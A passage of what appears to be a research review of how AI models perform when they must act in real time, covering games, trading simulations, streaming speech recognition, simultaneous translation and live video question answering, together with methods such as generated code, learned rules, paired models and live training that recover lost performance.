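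Models that compete against each other can also swap places under a clock. *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) staged one-on-one battles in a war game, first in turns with unlimited thinking time and then in real time. The reasoning model Kimi-K2-Thinking won every match in the turn-based league and came first of 14 models. In real time it won 21% and came 17th of 18. The two leagues had different line-ups, and a win rate depends on the opponents, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the clock. The two versions of Qwen3-30B, one of which reasons before it answers, are a better test because both played in both leagues. In turns, the reasoning version won 50% of its matches and the other version won 23%. In real time, the reasoning version won 42% and the other won 73%. The reasoning version took 95 actions per game, while the other took 492 and made more errors but still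 won more often.

### Speeding up the model instead

Kang and colleagues changed the speed of the model rather than the clock. They stored the model's internal numbers with fewer bits, which makes it faster but damages its answers if taken too far. Going from 16 bits to 8 usually barely reduces quality, so comparing the two versions comes close to changing only the clock. In Street Fighter, this step cut the latency of a 3-billion-parameter model from 349 to 222 milliseconds, and the faster version won 72.5% of 40 matches against the slower one.

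Further compression helped only up to a point. With 30% of its layers at 4 bits, the model answered in 200 milliseconds and won 80% of its matches. Raising the share to 60% cut the response time to 178 milliseconds, but the model won only 12.5% of its matches. The extra speed didn't help because a character needs about 200 milliseconds to complete a move, so an answer that comes sooner has to wait.

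The trading test replays the prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares on 5 August 2024. Each agent starts with $10,000, and when an opportunity appears, the simulated exchange gives better prices to the agents that respond first. The 14-billion-parameter model's daily return rose from 17.2% at a latency of 1,302 milliseconds to 23.1% at 801 milliseconds and 26.5% at 713, but fell to 12.9% at 623 milliseconds, after more compression.

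These profits do not indicate what an AI trader would earn. The test covers only two stocks on one day, and Kang and colleagues chose how quickly the price worsens as an agent delays, which determined how much latency would cost.

### How far the games resemble other live tasks

The studies establish that timing causes the loss, but the size of the loss depends on which tasks the researchers chose. Aggarwal and Welleck excluded games that a player could win by preparing everything in advance. They also had AI agents rework 87 of the 100 games, mostly because earlier versions did not require live reactions or let the player avoid them. One had a brake that stopped the moving parts. These choices make for a good test of real-time ability, but the 66-point gap was measured on tasks selected for time pressure. The average gap across everything people use live models for could be much smaller.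 Tang and colleagues also set time limits that required prompt action, though they kept the tasks feasible for people. Researchers partly choose what speed counts as "live", too. *The World Won't Wait* ran Temple at 30% to 70% of its original speed.

One of the two Gym-Anything-RT researchers played 20 randomly chosen live games, seeing each for the first time, and solved nine (45%) in an average of 2.2 minutes. With only one player and 20 games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 66%, and someone who helped design the project may have known what to expect. Still, a person can solve at least nine of the 20 games at full speed, while Astra passed only 9% of the full set.

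Tang and colleagues recruited 27 people, and five of them attempted each task. In the games, people succeeded 72% of the time and the best agent 32%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average in the games, compared with 2.9 to 11.1 seconds for the agents. On the web tasks, which include bidding in an auction and booking cinema seats, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and people 7%. The web tasks came with long, unfamiliar instructions, which the agents could read much faster than the participants could. A model can therefore lose most of its offline ability when it has to act in real time and still outperform people on the same live task, if the task depends more on reading than on reflexes.

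None of these experiments tests a dangerous task. The trading and auction tasks involve money and deadlines, but no agent has to win a stranger's trust or get past a defender. The finding most likely to carry over is that the loss in performance depends on how long the model takes compared with how quickly the situation changes. A ten-second delay should matter very little to an intruder in a computer network that nobody will check until morning, but ten seconds of silence would be conspicuous on a phone call. These examples extrapolate from games, though, and a call also depends on things that no game in these studies includes, such as tone of voice.

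The scores above also come mostly from models that work without help. Scripts that react for a model, pairs of fast and slow models, and training in games that keep running while the model thinks, as in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, can all reduce the drop in real-time performance.

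## Experiments that recover offline ability in real time

A slow model can do its reasoning before it has to act, or it can keep reasoning while something faster acts in its place. Researchers have tested both approaches, using programs, written rules, paired models and training. One way to compare the results is the share of the loss that a method recovers:

recovered share = (live score with the method − live score without it) / (paused score − live score without it)

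A share of 0% means the method made no difference, and 100% means the agent does as well in real time with the method as it did without it when the clock was paused. The share can exceed 100% because a method may also teach the agent to play better. These experiments leave the clock running and change the agent. They are product comparisons if they change its tools or instructions, and model comparisons if they change its weights.

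### Programs that act between replies

With code, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort passed 31% of the live games that Aggarwal and Welleck built, up from 9% without it. The model passed 75% when the games were paused, so code recovered 22 of the 66 points lost in live play, or a third.

Astra's programs can request screenshots and send the same mouse and keyboard actions that the model could already use, but they cannot read the web page's source code. In the hardest version of the moving-keyboard game, the player enters an eight-character code on 32 small keys. The keyboard rotates in three dimensions, and its motion is irregular and never repeats within an attempt. When Astra plays directly, it looks at a screenshot, reasons for several seconds and clicks where the key used to be. When it can write code, it spends those seconds working out how to find a key. Its program then takes a fresh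 screenshot, corrects for the keyboard's tilt, searches for the image of the next key, converts the position to screen coordinates and clicks. The program does this so quickly that it doesn't need to predict where the keyboard will go.

Other games do require prediction. To open a safe with turning gears, Astra's program tracked a marker on each gear, estimated its speed and released the clutch when the marker was due to reach its target.

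Code can also help with the puzzle itself. On the counterparts that require no quick reactions, it raised Astra's pass rate from 66% to 74%. This 8-point gain is much smaller than the 22-point gain in the live games, so most of the live gain probably comes from speed. The gain also depends on how well the model programs. At low effort, Astra rose from 8% to 14%, and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna rose from 1% to 5%.

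The game keeps running while the model writes its program, so the program has to be ready before the game is lost. Wen and colleagues had DeepSeek's R1 write code to play their three games, with 8,000 tokens per game step. In Freeway, where a simple search of possible moves finds a safe route, the code scored 0.70, compared with 0.23 when R1 planned the moves itself. In Snake, the code scored only 0.18. An example program searched five moves ahead and could not detect traps beyond that. In Overcooked, one program left the player standing still with an onion when all the pots were full, although the player could have put the onion down and served the finished soup.

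### Revising a program between attempts

A model that can practise has time between attempts to improve its game-playing program. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B up to eight one-minute attempts at each of 170 game tasks. After each attempt, the model studied the screenshots and timing records and rewrote its program. In a surfing game with a target of 800 points, its first program scored 751 and the revision scored 893.

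The best program from each series of attempts made 47.8% progress towards the goal on average. A 2-billion-parameter model trained to play directly made 30.9%. Because these results come from different models, Qiu and colleagues also had Qwen3.8-27B play 31 of the tasks directly. It made 26.5% progress this way and 32.3% through its programs.

Even the smaller difference overstates the programs' advantage, because their score is the best of up to eight attempts, while the direct player's is the average of single three-minute runs. The best of four direct runs averaged 36.9%, which is higher than the programs' score, although four runs took 12 minutes of play and the programs' attempts took at most eight. The programs' advantage over direct play is therefore less certain than it appears from the headline figures.

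In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote programs to play six Atari games. A program chose an action in 11.4 microseconds, while a model that chose each action itself took 1.29 seconds. The programs also improved as the model revised them. In Pong, an early version moved the paddle towards the ball's current position and kept arriving late. After seeing a record of the game, the model changed the program to aim for where the ball would be five time steps later and to position the paddle more precisely, and the score rose from −8 to +18.

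But revision often made a program worse. In 72% of the 360 Atari games, the program scored below the best result so far in its series, so Ahmed and colleagues kept a copy of the best version.

Slow models are also a problem in robotics. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote a program for two simulated robot hands playing the piano. The program sends new joint positions 20 times a second, much faster than the model could choose them one at a time. *HuGo* (2026) uses the same approach for humanoid robots and warns that code that looks sensible can still fail when the robot doesn't follow a command exactly or touches an object.

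### Rules written between games

*The World Won't Wait* describes TORSI, a method that stores the results of slow reasoning as written rules. It uses GPT-6.1-sol as a slow teacher and Jev, the fast decision model, as the student. The student plays ten practice tasks per type of game. The teacher analyzes the failures, returns to saved moments in those games and tries other moves with the clock paused or slowed. It then drafts rules, checks how the student performs with them at live speed, and revises them. Jev uses the rules in later games without the teacher's help.

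The rules are short and practical. For example, one Mario rule is to release the jump button before jumping again, and one Snake rule is to keep an escape route open instead of chasing food into a dead end.

Jev plays ten separate validation tasks with both the old rules and the new ones, and adopts the new ones only if their average score is higher. This guards against rules that only fit the games the teacher has studied. Another ten tasks, which are not used to write or choose the rules, provide the final score. In the second round, new rules lowered the validation score from 32.5 to 22.4 for Mario and from 47.0 to 26.3 for the obstacle game Temple, so Jev kept its first-round rules for both games and adopted the second-round rules for the other four.

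| Game | Jev, live | Jev with rules, live | Jev, paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 21.8 | 25.0 | 29.3 |
| Snake | 15.0 | 26.6 | 39.7 |
| Tetris | 17.7 | 27.8 | 26.7 |
| Temple | 10.9 | 24.9 | 25.7 |
| River | 8.6 | 24.9 | 41.6 |
| Bird | 7.1 | 16.0 | 6.9 |
| Average | 13.5 | 24.2 | 28.3 |

The recovered share is 72% on average, but the rules must have improved Jev's play as well as its timing, because in Tetris and Bird it scored higher live with the rules than with the clock paused and no rules. To separate the two effects, researchers would also have to test Jev with the rules on a paused clock. With the rules, Jev's live average is still only 55% of the 43.9 that its teacher scored with the clock paused.

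An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see which ones matter, showed that the teacher needs practice. With rules based only on a study of Jev's failures, the average score after one round was 13.1, slightly below the 13.5 Jev scored with no new rules. The average was 14.1 when the teacher also tried out other moves, and 13.1 when the student tested the draft rules but the teacher did not practise. When the teacher practised and the student tested the rules, it was 19.4. The variants did not all get the same amount of practice, which may explain some of the difference.

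The final rules also helped three other models that had not helped write them. StartLux 4B, a small decision model, doubled its average score from 12.2 to 25.1, though most of the gain came from Temple, where it rose from 2 to 65. The larger StartLux 27B improved its average from 16.6 to 20.4 but got worse at Tetris and Temple.

### Acting while still thinking

Preparation requires a chance to practise. Without one, an agent can still divide the work while the game is running. The simplest way is a queue of actions that the game carries out while the model works on the next batch. Qiu and colleagues worked out how far ahead such a model has to plan. Suppose it needs *L* seconds to reply. When it looks at the screen, the queue must hold at least *L* seconds of actions, or it will run out before the reply arrives. The new batch must also last *L* seconds, to cover the wait for the next reply.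 The last action in each batch therefore takes effect at least

*L* + *L* = 2*L*

seconds after the observation that it is based on. For Qwen3.8-27B, which typically took about four seconds, this means planning eight seconds ahead. In the 31-task test, a queue designed for six-second replies raised progress only from 25.0% to 26.5%, compared with the benchmark's standard set-up. A queue designed for three-second replies lowered it to 21.8%, because 72% of the replies took longer than that.

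AgileThinker, the method of Wen and colleagues, avoids committing so far ahead by running two models in parallel. The slow model, R1, reasons continuously about a position that may already be out of date. Near the end of each game step, the fast model, V3, reads the current position and whatever R1 has written so far, then chooses the next action. In one game of Snake, V3 alone went for the nearest food and crashed three moves later. R1's analysis had identified this food as a trap, and AgileThinker went for a safer piece.

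These are the scores at the highest time pressure, 4,000 tokens per game step, where 1 is the best possible:

| Game | Slow model alone | Fast model alone | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Snake | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Overcooked | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

AgileThinker recovered 61% of the loss, measured against the slow model's score of 0.92 at the lowest time pressure. It also did better than either model alone when time in the games was measured in actual seconds.

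Combining two models does not always beat using one alone. In Snake, AgileThinker scored lower than the fast model at the highest time pressure and lower than the slow one at the lowest. With the later model DeepSeek-V3.2 in both roles, on the hard versions of the games, AgileThinker averaged 0.39 at the highest pressure, slightly below the fast mode alone, which averaged 0.42. The division of time also matters. If the fast model gets too few tokens, it can't use the plan, and if it gets too many, it finishes early and misses the slow model's latest reasoning. The best allowance for the fast model was about 5,000 of 8,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games.

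AgileThinker also needs access to the slow model's reasoning as the model writes it, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not provide when Wen and colleagues ran their study. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the fast model could read only the slow model's finished answers. The pair scored 0.26 in Freeway at the highest time pressure, compared with 0.12 for the fast model alone and 0.05 for the slow model alone. A developer can read its own model's reasoning, so this mainly affects outsiders. Voice products that use delegation similarly divide the work between a fast model and a slow one.

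### Training with the clock running

*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* changes the model itself, using three techniques to train Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to learn when to stop thinking while playing Frogger and Snake. The first was to keep the game running while the model thought during training, so that it experienced the consequences of delay. The second was to insert each new game state into the model's reasoning as it occurred. Agents usually get a new observation only after acting, but this one could take account of an approaching car halfway through a thought. The third was to increase the game's speed gradually. Training began with an allowance of 1,600 tokens per game step, which was cut by about a fifth every 40 training steps to reach a target of 50 over the 640-step run.

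For comparison, the researchers made four other versions of the same model. The first learned from games that paused until it acted. A "budget" version had to stop reasoning and act within each game step, and a reactive version did not reason. The fourth was an AgileThinker built from the first version.

The table shows how often three of these agents won a Frogger task that was not in the training set, in which the frog has to cross the road and return to its starting square:

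| Tokens per game step | Trained on waiting games | Budget version | All three techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49% | 97% | 95% |
| 200 | 8% | 28% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 27% | 88% |
| 50 | 0% | 24% | 69% |

The agents failed for different reasons. The one trained on waiting games lost only when a car hit the frog while the agent was thinking. The budget version always acted in time, but at 50 tokens per step it made a fatal move in 76% of games. The agent trained with all three techniques lost 19% of its games by acting too late and 12% through bad moves.

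The study gives no scores for games with the clock paused. The agent trained on games that waited for its moves lost only because of delay, so it would presumably have won almost every paused game. If so, training recovered roughly 70% of the performance lost to delay at the highest speed.

In Snake, how much each technique helped depended on the game's speed. With 50 tokens per step, the agent trained on waiting games scored 0.02 on average on the tasks used in training. The average rose to 0.55 with live training, 0.60 with the inserted observations and 0.85 with the gradual increase in speed. At 200 tokens per step, the inserted observations helped much more, raising the score from 0.56 to 0.94.

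AgileThinker did badly here, earning 18% of the available reward on tasks outside the training set, averaged over all speeds. That was no more than the model it was built from earned, while the agent trained with all three techniques earned 83%. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* attributes this to the lack of live training. The test was also much harsher than the original one. It allowed at most 400 tokens per step instead of at least 4,000, and a small model that had learned to reason without any time limit filled both of AgileThinker's roles. The two studies are therefore consistent, but they show that AgileThinker's results at one speed are weak evidence of how it performs at another.

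Training doesn't always work well, either. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra direct further training of their 2-billion-parameter player on a single block-stacking game. The player's average tower grew from 1.75 to 3.25 layers, out of a possible 30. A human-written program completed the tower in 14 of 16 simulated games, despite a three-second delay.

### What a live score leaves out

A live test of an unprepared agent can greatly understate what a prepared user could get from the same model. Astra's 9% accurately measures how it does when it chooses every click itself, but using code more than tripled that score. Even the higher score is not an upper limit, because Astra wrote its programs during the game and had no practice rounds. Preparation can also be cheap. Both rounds of TORSI, for all six games, cost $24.39 in fees for the two models, and whoever has the finished rules can give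 them to other models at almost no cost. A live score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports what preparation the agent had, which matters for elicitation in tests of dangerous capabilities.

However, TORSI needs saved or restartable games, and the training in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* needs control over the game's speed. An attacker with a copy of a program can restart it as often as necessary, but a caller who has made someone suspicious can't restart the conversation with a different opening. Practice on other people might still help the caller.

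Preparation also depends on knowing what kind of thing will happen. Astra's program could handle a keyboard that moved unpredictably because Astra knew that the keys would move and what they looked like. Ahmed and colleagues tested changes to the rules themselves by writing programs for the game Flappy Bird and then altering its physics. The programs still worked with stronger gravity, added drag or a narrower gap between the pipes. They failed under some other changes until the researchers adjusted the numbers in the code. When gravity was reversed, adjusting the numbers was not enough, and the model would have had to write a different program.

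## Transcribing, translating and understanding a live stream

A program that transcribes speech does not affect what the speaker says next, and a transcript of a sentence from two seconds ago is still correct. Outdated observations, which greatly reduce performance in the games, therefore matter less when a system only interprets its input. Its main handicap is that it has not yet received later input. It can reduce this handicap by waiting, so the practical question is how long it must wait to match its offline performance.

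### Speech recognition

Researchers usually score transcripts by word error rate (WER). They compare the transcript with a correct one and count the substituted words (*S*), deleted words (*D*) and inserted words (*I*). They then divide the total by the number of words in the correct transcript (*N*):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If a caller says "cancel my appointment on Thursday" and the transcript is "cancel an appointment Thursday", the transcript has one substitution and one deletion in five words, which is a word error rate (WER) of 40%. Lower is better, so the offline-to-streaming gap here is the streaming WER minus the offline WER.

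Look-ahead helps because the next words often clarify what the last one was. "I want two" and "I want to" sound the same, but a following "tickets" or "leave" shows which one the speaker meant. People say roughly two or three words per second, so half a second of look-ahead usually includes the next word.

*Voxtral Realtime* (2026) presents a streaming speech recogniser from the French company Mistral that can run at different delays. Every 80 milliseconds, the model outputs either a piece of text or a marker that means "wait". It writes a word only when the word is complete and the chosen delay has passed. Mistral varied this delay between 80 milliseconds and 2.4 seconds during training, so users can adjust it without changing the model. The table shows its word error rates beside those of two offline models, OpenAI's Whisper and Mistral's Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2. FLEURS covers 13 languages,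 and Common Voice consists of recordings by volunteers. For Chinese and Japanese, the figures count wrong characters instead of words.

| Model | Delay | Short English recordings | Long English recordings | FLEURS | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Realtime | 240 ms | 9.95% | 9.29% | 10.80% | 19.22% |
| Voxtral Realtime | 480 ms | 8.47% | 7.73% | 8.72% | 15.24% |
| Voxtral Realtime | 960 ms | 7.94% | 7.13% | 7.70% | 11.99% |
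| Voxtral Realtime | 2,400 ms | 7.72% | 6.93% | 6.73% | 10.47% |
| Whisper | Offline | 8.39% | 7.97% | 8.23% | 14.25% |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | Offline | 7.27% | 7.11% | 5.90% | 8.07% |

The four streaming rows come from one model, so comparing them shows how delay affects error. The first extra quarter of a second of delay removes 1.5 to 4 points of error. Going from 960 to 2,400 milliseconds adds six times as much delay but removes only 0.2 to 1.5 points.

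The streaming and offline rows come from different models, so the gap between them depends on which models are compared. Voxtral Realtime roughly matches Whisper at a delay of 480 milliseconds, but Whisper is an older model. Against Mistral's better offline model, the gap on long English recordings nearly closes at 960 milliseconds. At 2.4 seconds, the gap is still 0.8 points on FLEURS and 2.4 points on Common Voice.

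Retention is high even at short delays. The FLEURS results at 480 milliseconds convert to success rates of 91.3% for the streaming model and 94.1% for Mistral's offline one, a retention of 97%. That figure slightly understates the gap, because the streaming model makes almost 50% more errors.

Later context helps more when the audio is unclear. At 480 milliseconds, the gap between the two Mistral models is 0.5 points on LibriSpeech's clean audiobook recordings and 4.6 points on CHiME-4's noisy recordings.

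Some of the extra errors that streaming seems to cause are unrelated to look-ahead. When Mistral fed the model about two and a half seconds of silence before each recording, its error rate on long English recordings fell from 10.98% to 7.73%. The silence added no delay, yet it helped more than raising the look-ahead from 240 to 960 milliseconds. More look-ahead also doesn't help every model equally. In Mistral's tests, doubling the delay of NVIDIA's Nemotron Streaming from 560 to 1,120 milliseconds lowered its error rate on short English recordings only from 9.59% to 9.41%.

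Developers can also feed an offline recogniser short chunks of live audio. *Turning Whisper into Real-Time Transcription System* (2023) did this with Whisper and found lower error rates offline, because the offline version can use later context and its software is better at dividing long recordings into pieces. A drop in accuracy after such a conversion therefore reflects both the loss of later context and the poorer division of the audio.

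Live products differ in how early they finalise their text. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compares dictation systems. Two of them finalised some text before the speaker finished, in 95% and 96% of messages respectively. A third, listed as RT Whisper, never did. A system that finalises nothing until the speaker stops can use the whole message as context, but the user has to wait for the text.

The same product comparison shows that background noise can matter far more than look-ahead. It used 100 sentences, each in a clean version and in versions recorded by a distant microphone in a room. A television playing in the room raised the error rate by 40 points for Deepgram's system and by 2.6 points for Zoom's, an increase that could be chance. An offline test on clean audio could therefore badly misjudge a live system for reasons unrelated to timing.

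### Translation and the wait-k rule

Translation often needs more look-ahead than transcription, because languages order their words differently. The simplest policy for a live translator is the wait-k rule, which keeps the translation *k* words behind the speaker. The system reads *k* words, writes one, reads another, writes another, and so on. Before it writes word number *t* of the translation, it has read

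k + t − 1

words of the original, or the whole sentence if that is shorter.

In the earlier German sentence, "Ich habe den Vertrag gestern unterschrieben" ("I signed the contract yesterday"), the verb "unterschrieben" is the sixth word, but its translation, "signed", is the second word in English. With *k* = 2, the system has to write its second word after reading only "Ich habe den", so it can only guess the verb. To have read all six words by then, it needs *k* = 5 (*k* + 2 − 1 = 6). If the speaker adds "nach einem langen Gespräch mit meiner Anwältin" ("after a long conversation with my lawyer") before the verb, those seven words raise the necessary *k* to 12. Always using *k* = 12 would also delay the translation of every sentence that doesn't need it.

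The opposite case adds delay but doesn't reduce accuracy. *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (Koshkin, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "I met the man who was wearing a red hat" and goes on to describe his suitcase. In Japanese, "met" goes at the end and the description goes before "man". The system receives the verb early, so it doesn't need to guess, but it can't output the verb until it has translated the description.

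Newer systems adjust how long they wait. One policy, local agreement, shows only the words that are the same in two successive drafts. Another, AlignAtt, checks which part of the audio the model relies on most for its next word. If that part is too close to the end of the audio received so far, the system waits for more speech.

Koshkin and colleagues instead trained their model, Hikari, to output a "wait" marker when it needs more input. In its training examples, each translated word appears only after the speaker has finished saying the corresponding source word, so the model learns when to wait and how to translate from the same examples. On the sentence about the man with the red hat, it paused for nearly two seconds and then wrote much of the Japanese in a burst.

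A system can also need less look-ahead if its translation stays closer to the speaker's word order. In *SimPOTrans*, Tan, Ouchi and Sakti (2026) started with an offline translation model and trained it further on speech that arrived in two-second chunks. The training rewarded accurate translations and penalised those that departed too far from the speaker's word order. It also penalised repeating text from the previous chunk, the most common error when the offline model first worked with partial input. The speech and translations came from an ordinary offline dataset, with no examples of live interpreting.

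### One translation model, offline and live

The offline and simultaneous tracks of the 2026 IWSLT campaign have different entrants and only partly overlapping test material, so the official rankings do not show how much quality is lost when translation is live. Sharipov Ortega and Macháček (2026) did run the same model in both modes. In *A Pocket Offline Model for Simultaneous Speech Translation*, they combined Canary, an offline model with one billion parameters, with the AlignAtt policy and tested it on recordings of English scientific talks that the organisers had provided for development.

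XCOMET-XL is a trained metric that rates translations from 0 to 1, and BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference. Higher scores are better on both. The delays don't include computation time, so actual delays would be longer.

| Translation into | Setting | Delay | XCOMET-XL | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Offline | – | 0.793 | 25.0 |
| German | Live, limit of 4 seconds | 3.8 s | 0.878 | 31.7 |
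| German | Live, limit of 2 seconds | 1.7 s | 0.774 | 20.7 |
| Italian | Offline | – | 0.705 | 36.8 |
| Italian | Live, limit of 4 seconds | 3.3 s | 0.823 | 43.6 |
| Italian | Live, limit of 2 seconds | 2.0 s | 0.762 | 34.8 |

With the longer delay, the live version scored higher than the offline one on both BLEU and XCOMET-XL in both languages. Its retention on XCOMET-XL was 111% for German and 117% for Italian. With the shorter delay, it scored lower on both measures in German, while in Italian it scored higher on XCOMET-XL and lower on BLEU.

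Missing context cannot improve a translation, so the live version must have differed from the offline run in some other way. The offline run used Canary's default settings. The live version filtered out silence and noise, which can make such models output words nobody said, and it handled long talks differently. Sharipov Ortega and Macháček also searched for the live settings that scored best and reported results on development data, which favours the live version. They did not test which of these differences mattered most.

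By the upper-bound argument, the best possible offline score for German is at least 0.878, but the published offline score is 0.793. An evaluator who took the published score as a ceiling on live performance would have been wrong, because less effort had gone into the offline run.

The live settings also affect translation quality. In Czech-to-English translation, two versions of the system had delays of 1.99 and 2.00 seconds, but one scored 23.9 on BLEU and the other 27.8. The higher-scoring version received audio in half-second chunks and held back more of its draft, while the other used chunks of two and a half seconds and held back very little.

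*Streaming Speech-to-Text Translation with a SpeechLLM* (2026) also finds little or no loss at short delays, though it compares different models. At a latency of one to two seconds, its streaming system translated English into French better than an offline baseline did, and English into Korean about as well. According to Koshkin and colleagues, the IWSLT 2026 report found that large models with higher latency did not always produce proportionally better results.

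### Answering questions about live video

A video model may need information from several minutes earlier, but storing every frame of a long stream would fill the memory of any graphics chip, so the model has to select what to keep. Many tests avoid this problem by cutting the video off at the moment of the question and giving the model that clip to process offline. The model then can't use later frames, but it has unlimited time to process the earlier ones.

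*StreamingEval* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models more strictly. One program plays the video at one frame per second, a second encodes each frame and stores it in memory, and a third answers questions from whatever the memory contains at that moment. If encoding falls behind, the newest frames are missing from memory. Six of the models are offline models, which were given a half-gigabyte memory that discards the oldest frames when full. The other six are online models with their own methods for handling streams.

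The main question set, OVO-Bench, has questions about what is happening now, questions about earlier events, and questions that the model can answer only once something further has happened. Averaging the scores of the six models in each group gives:

| Type of question | Offline models | Online models |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 71% | 52% |
| Past | 46% | 41% |
| Future | 44% | 44% |
| Overall | 54% | 46% |

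Models built for streaming did worse overall than offline models on a streaming test. *StreamingEval* attributes this to the way the streaming models compress or discard old frames. But the test compares different models, and the two groups also differ in age. The best offline model, Qwen3-VL-8B, dates from 2025, while the weakest streaming model, Flash-VStream, dates from 2024. The study also gives no scores with the whole video available, so it doesn't show how much any model lost by working live.

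Some "online" models are too slow for live use. VideoChatOnline processed only 0.14 frames per second, or about one frame every seven seconds, and would fall further behind the longer the stream lasted. A newer version of Flash-VStream raised the overall score from 33% to 50% but lowered its top speed from eight frames per second to one.

Changing the memory size of a single model gives cleaner evidence. For each of three models, accuracy was almost the same with 1 and 1.5 gigabytes of memory, but dropped clearly as memory shrank from 1 to 0.1 gigabytes. A model processing live video can therefore lose accuracy because it no longer has earlier input, not only because later input hasn't arrived yet.

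### Deciding when to speak

In most video tests, the model answers when it is asked a question. A live assistant may instead get an instruction such as "Tell me when the water boils". It then has to stay silent while the water simmers and speak only once, when it boils. Voice assistants similarly have to decide whether to speak at each pause in a conversation.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *InteractionBench*, test this with 1,060 interactions based on 812 videos. They give three scores, each from 0 to 100. Content accuracy measures whether the reply is right. Timing accuracy gives full credit for a reply as soon as the evidence appears and takes off a fifth for each second of delay. Silence compliance starts at 100 and falls with every premature or repeated reply:

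silence compliance = 100 × (1 − unnecessary replies / events)

with a minimum of zero. The overall score combines all three, so a system can't do well by talking constantly. A script that always spoke scored 98.8 for timing and 0 overall.

Ordinary models speak only when prompted, so Song and colleagues prompted them once per second to either speak or stay silent. In one video, a traffic light turned green four times. Qwen3-VL-8B spoke 104 times, of which five were too early, four were correct and 95 were repeats. JoyAI-VL, a system built for live interaction, spoke only three times and missed three of the four green lights. Both identified the light correctly whenever they spoke, so both would have received full marks on a test of content alone.

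Qwen3-VL-8B scored 77.8 for timing and 10.9 for silence across the benchmark. In 69 of the videos, the event named in the instruction never happened, and JoyAI-VL raised a false alarm in 90% of them. Other tests paired real events with near misses from the same video. For a model counting baskets, a near miss might be a shot that bounces off the rim. No model with publicly available weights responded to the real event and ignored the near misses in even a third of these tests.

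Song and colleagues also calculated how the systems would have scored with every unnecessary reply deleted and the others unchanged. On a subset of the tasks, this raised the overall score by 32.3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 25.5 for JoyAI-VL. Deleting replies at random did not have this effect, because it also removed correct ones. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from choosing badly when to speak, rather than from failing to understand the video.

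Part of the problem is that the models received each question without a record of what they had just said. When Song and colleagues let six open models see their previous replies, silence compliance rose for all six. The overall score rose for only three and fell for the other three, since a model that speaks less can also miss events.

In these tests the model receives the video as a stream, but the video pauses while the model decides whether to speak. Replaying the results with the models' measured response times lowered timing accuracy by at most 7.6 points for models that could keep up with one question per second, and by up to 41.5 points for models that ran on their developers' servers. An agent using Claude Sonnet 5 scored 61.2 overall, above the 53.6 of human volunteers, but the video paused for about half a minute for each of its decisions, while the volunteers watched at normal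 speed.

### Do offline scores predict live ones?

Song and colleagues also gave models the whole video and asked them what they would say and when. They conclude that offline scores are a poor guide to live behaviour. Of six open models, Qwen3-VL-4B had the best offline accuracy but came fifth in the live ranking. Gemma-3n came last offline, leaving 43.8% of the fixed-answer questions unanswered, but had the best timing live. Across eight set-ups tested on identical items, offline and live scores had little correlation (0.18 for content, 0.06 for timing and −0.08 for silence).

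These correlations are less conclusive than they look. With only eight set-ups, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The items also came only from the four tasks that require waiting or repeated updates. And Qwen3-VL-4B's fall to fifth place compares offline content accuracy with a live score that also counts timing and silence. With the overall score for both, the ranking is more stable:

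| Model | Overall score, whole video | Overall score, live |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.7 | 34.8 |
| LLaVA-OV2 | 33.9 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 33.8 | 26.2 |
| MiniCPM-o | 30.6 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 27.2 | 18.7 |
| Gemma-3n | 16.1 | 27.8 |

The first two places are the same in both columns, but the order below them changes. Qwen3-VL-4B still drops from third to fifth.

Similar overall scores can also hide large differences between tasks, as these content scores for Qwen3-VL-8B show:

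| Task | Whole video | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from the current view | 63.9 | 75.3 |
| Answer from an earlier view | 67.9 | 24.4 |
| Respond after a certain time or sequence | 6.3 | 66.7 |
| Report an event | 13.1 | 78.7 |
| Keep a running count | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Comment on the action | 4.7 | 57.1 |

The live model did much worse at recalling earlier scenes because it received only the last 16 frames, which cover eight seconds. JoyAI-VL, which has a longer memory, scored 71.8 on this task.

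The model was worse at reporting events when it had the whole video. It had to work out when each event happened, and its timing score was 4.0, compared with 79.1 live. Timing is probably easier live because the model only has to say "now" when an event happens. The offline model could in principle have gone through the video second by second, as in the upper-bound argument, but the test did not require it to. Giving Claude Sonnet 5 tools to inspect chosen frames of the finished video raised its timing score on the same task from 5.6 to 50.0. As with Canary, the low offline score reflects how the researchers ran the test and is weak evidence about the model's limits.

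### Why the loss differs so much

The measured loss depends partly on how closely the offline and live systems match. Running one model at several delays isolates the effect of look-ahead, but Voxtral Realtime never gets the whole recording, so it has no true offline score. Cutting its delay from 2.4 seconds to 480 milliseconds worsens its FLEURS score by 2.0 points. At 480 milliseconds, it scores 2.8 points worse than Mistral's offline model, but differences in size, training data and tuning may also contribute to that gap.

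Differences in age and size between models can hide the performance lost in real-time use as well as exaggerate it. Voxtral Realtime matches Whisper partly because it is newer and larger. Its audio component has 970 million parameters, compared with Whisper's 640 million, and it also has a language model of 3.4 billion. In StreamingEval, some of the offline models have the advantage of being newer. Using the same weights for both modes, as with Canary, removes differences in size and training data, but not in tuning.

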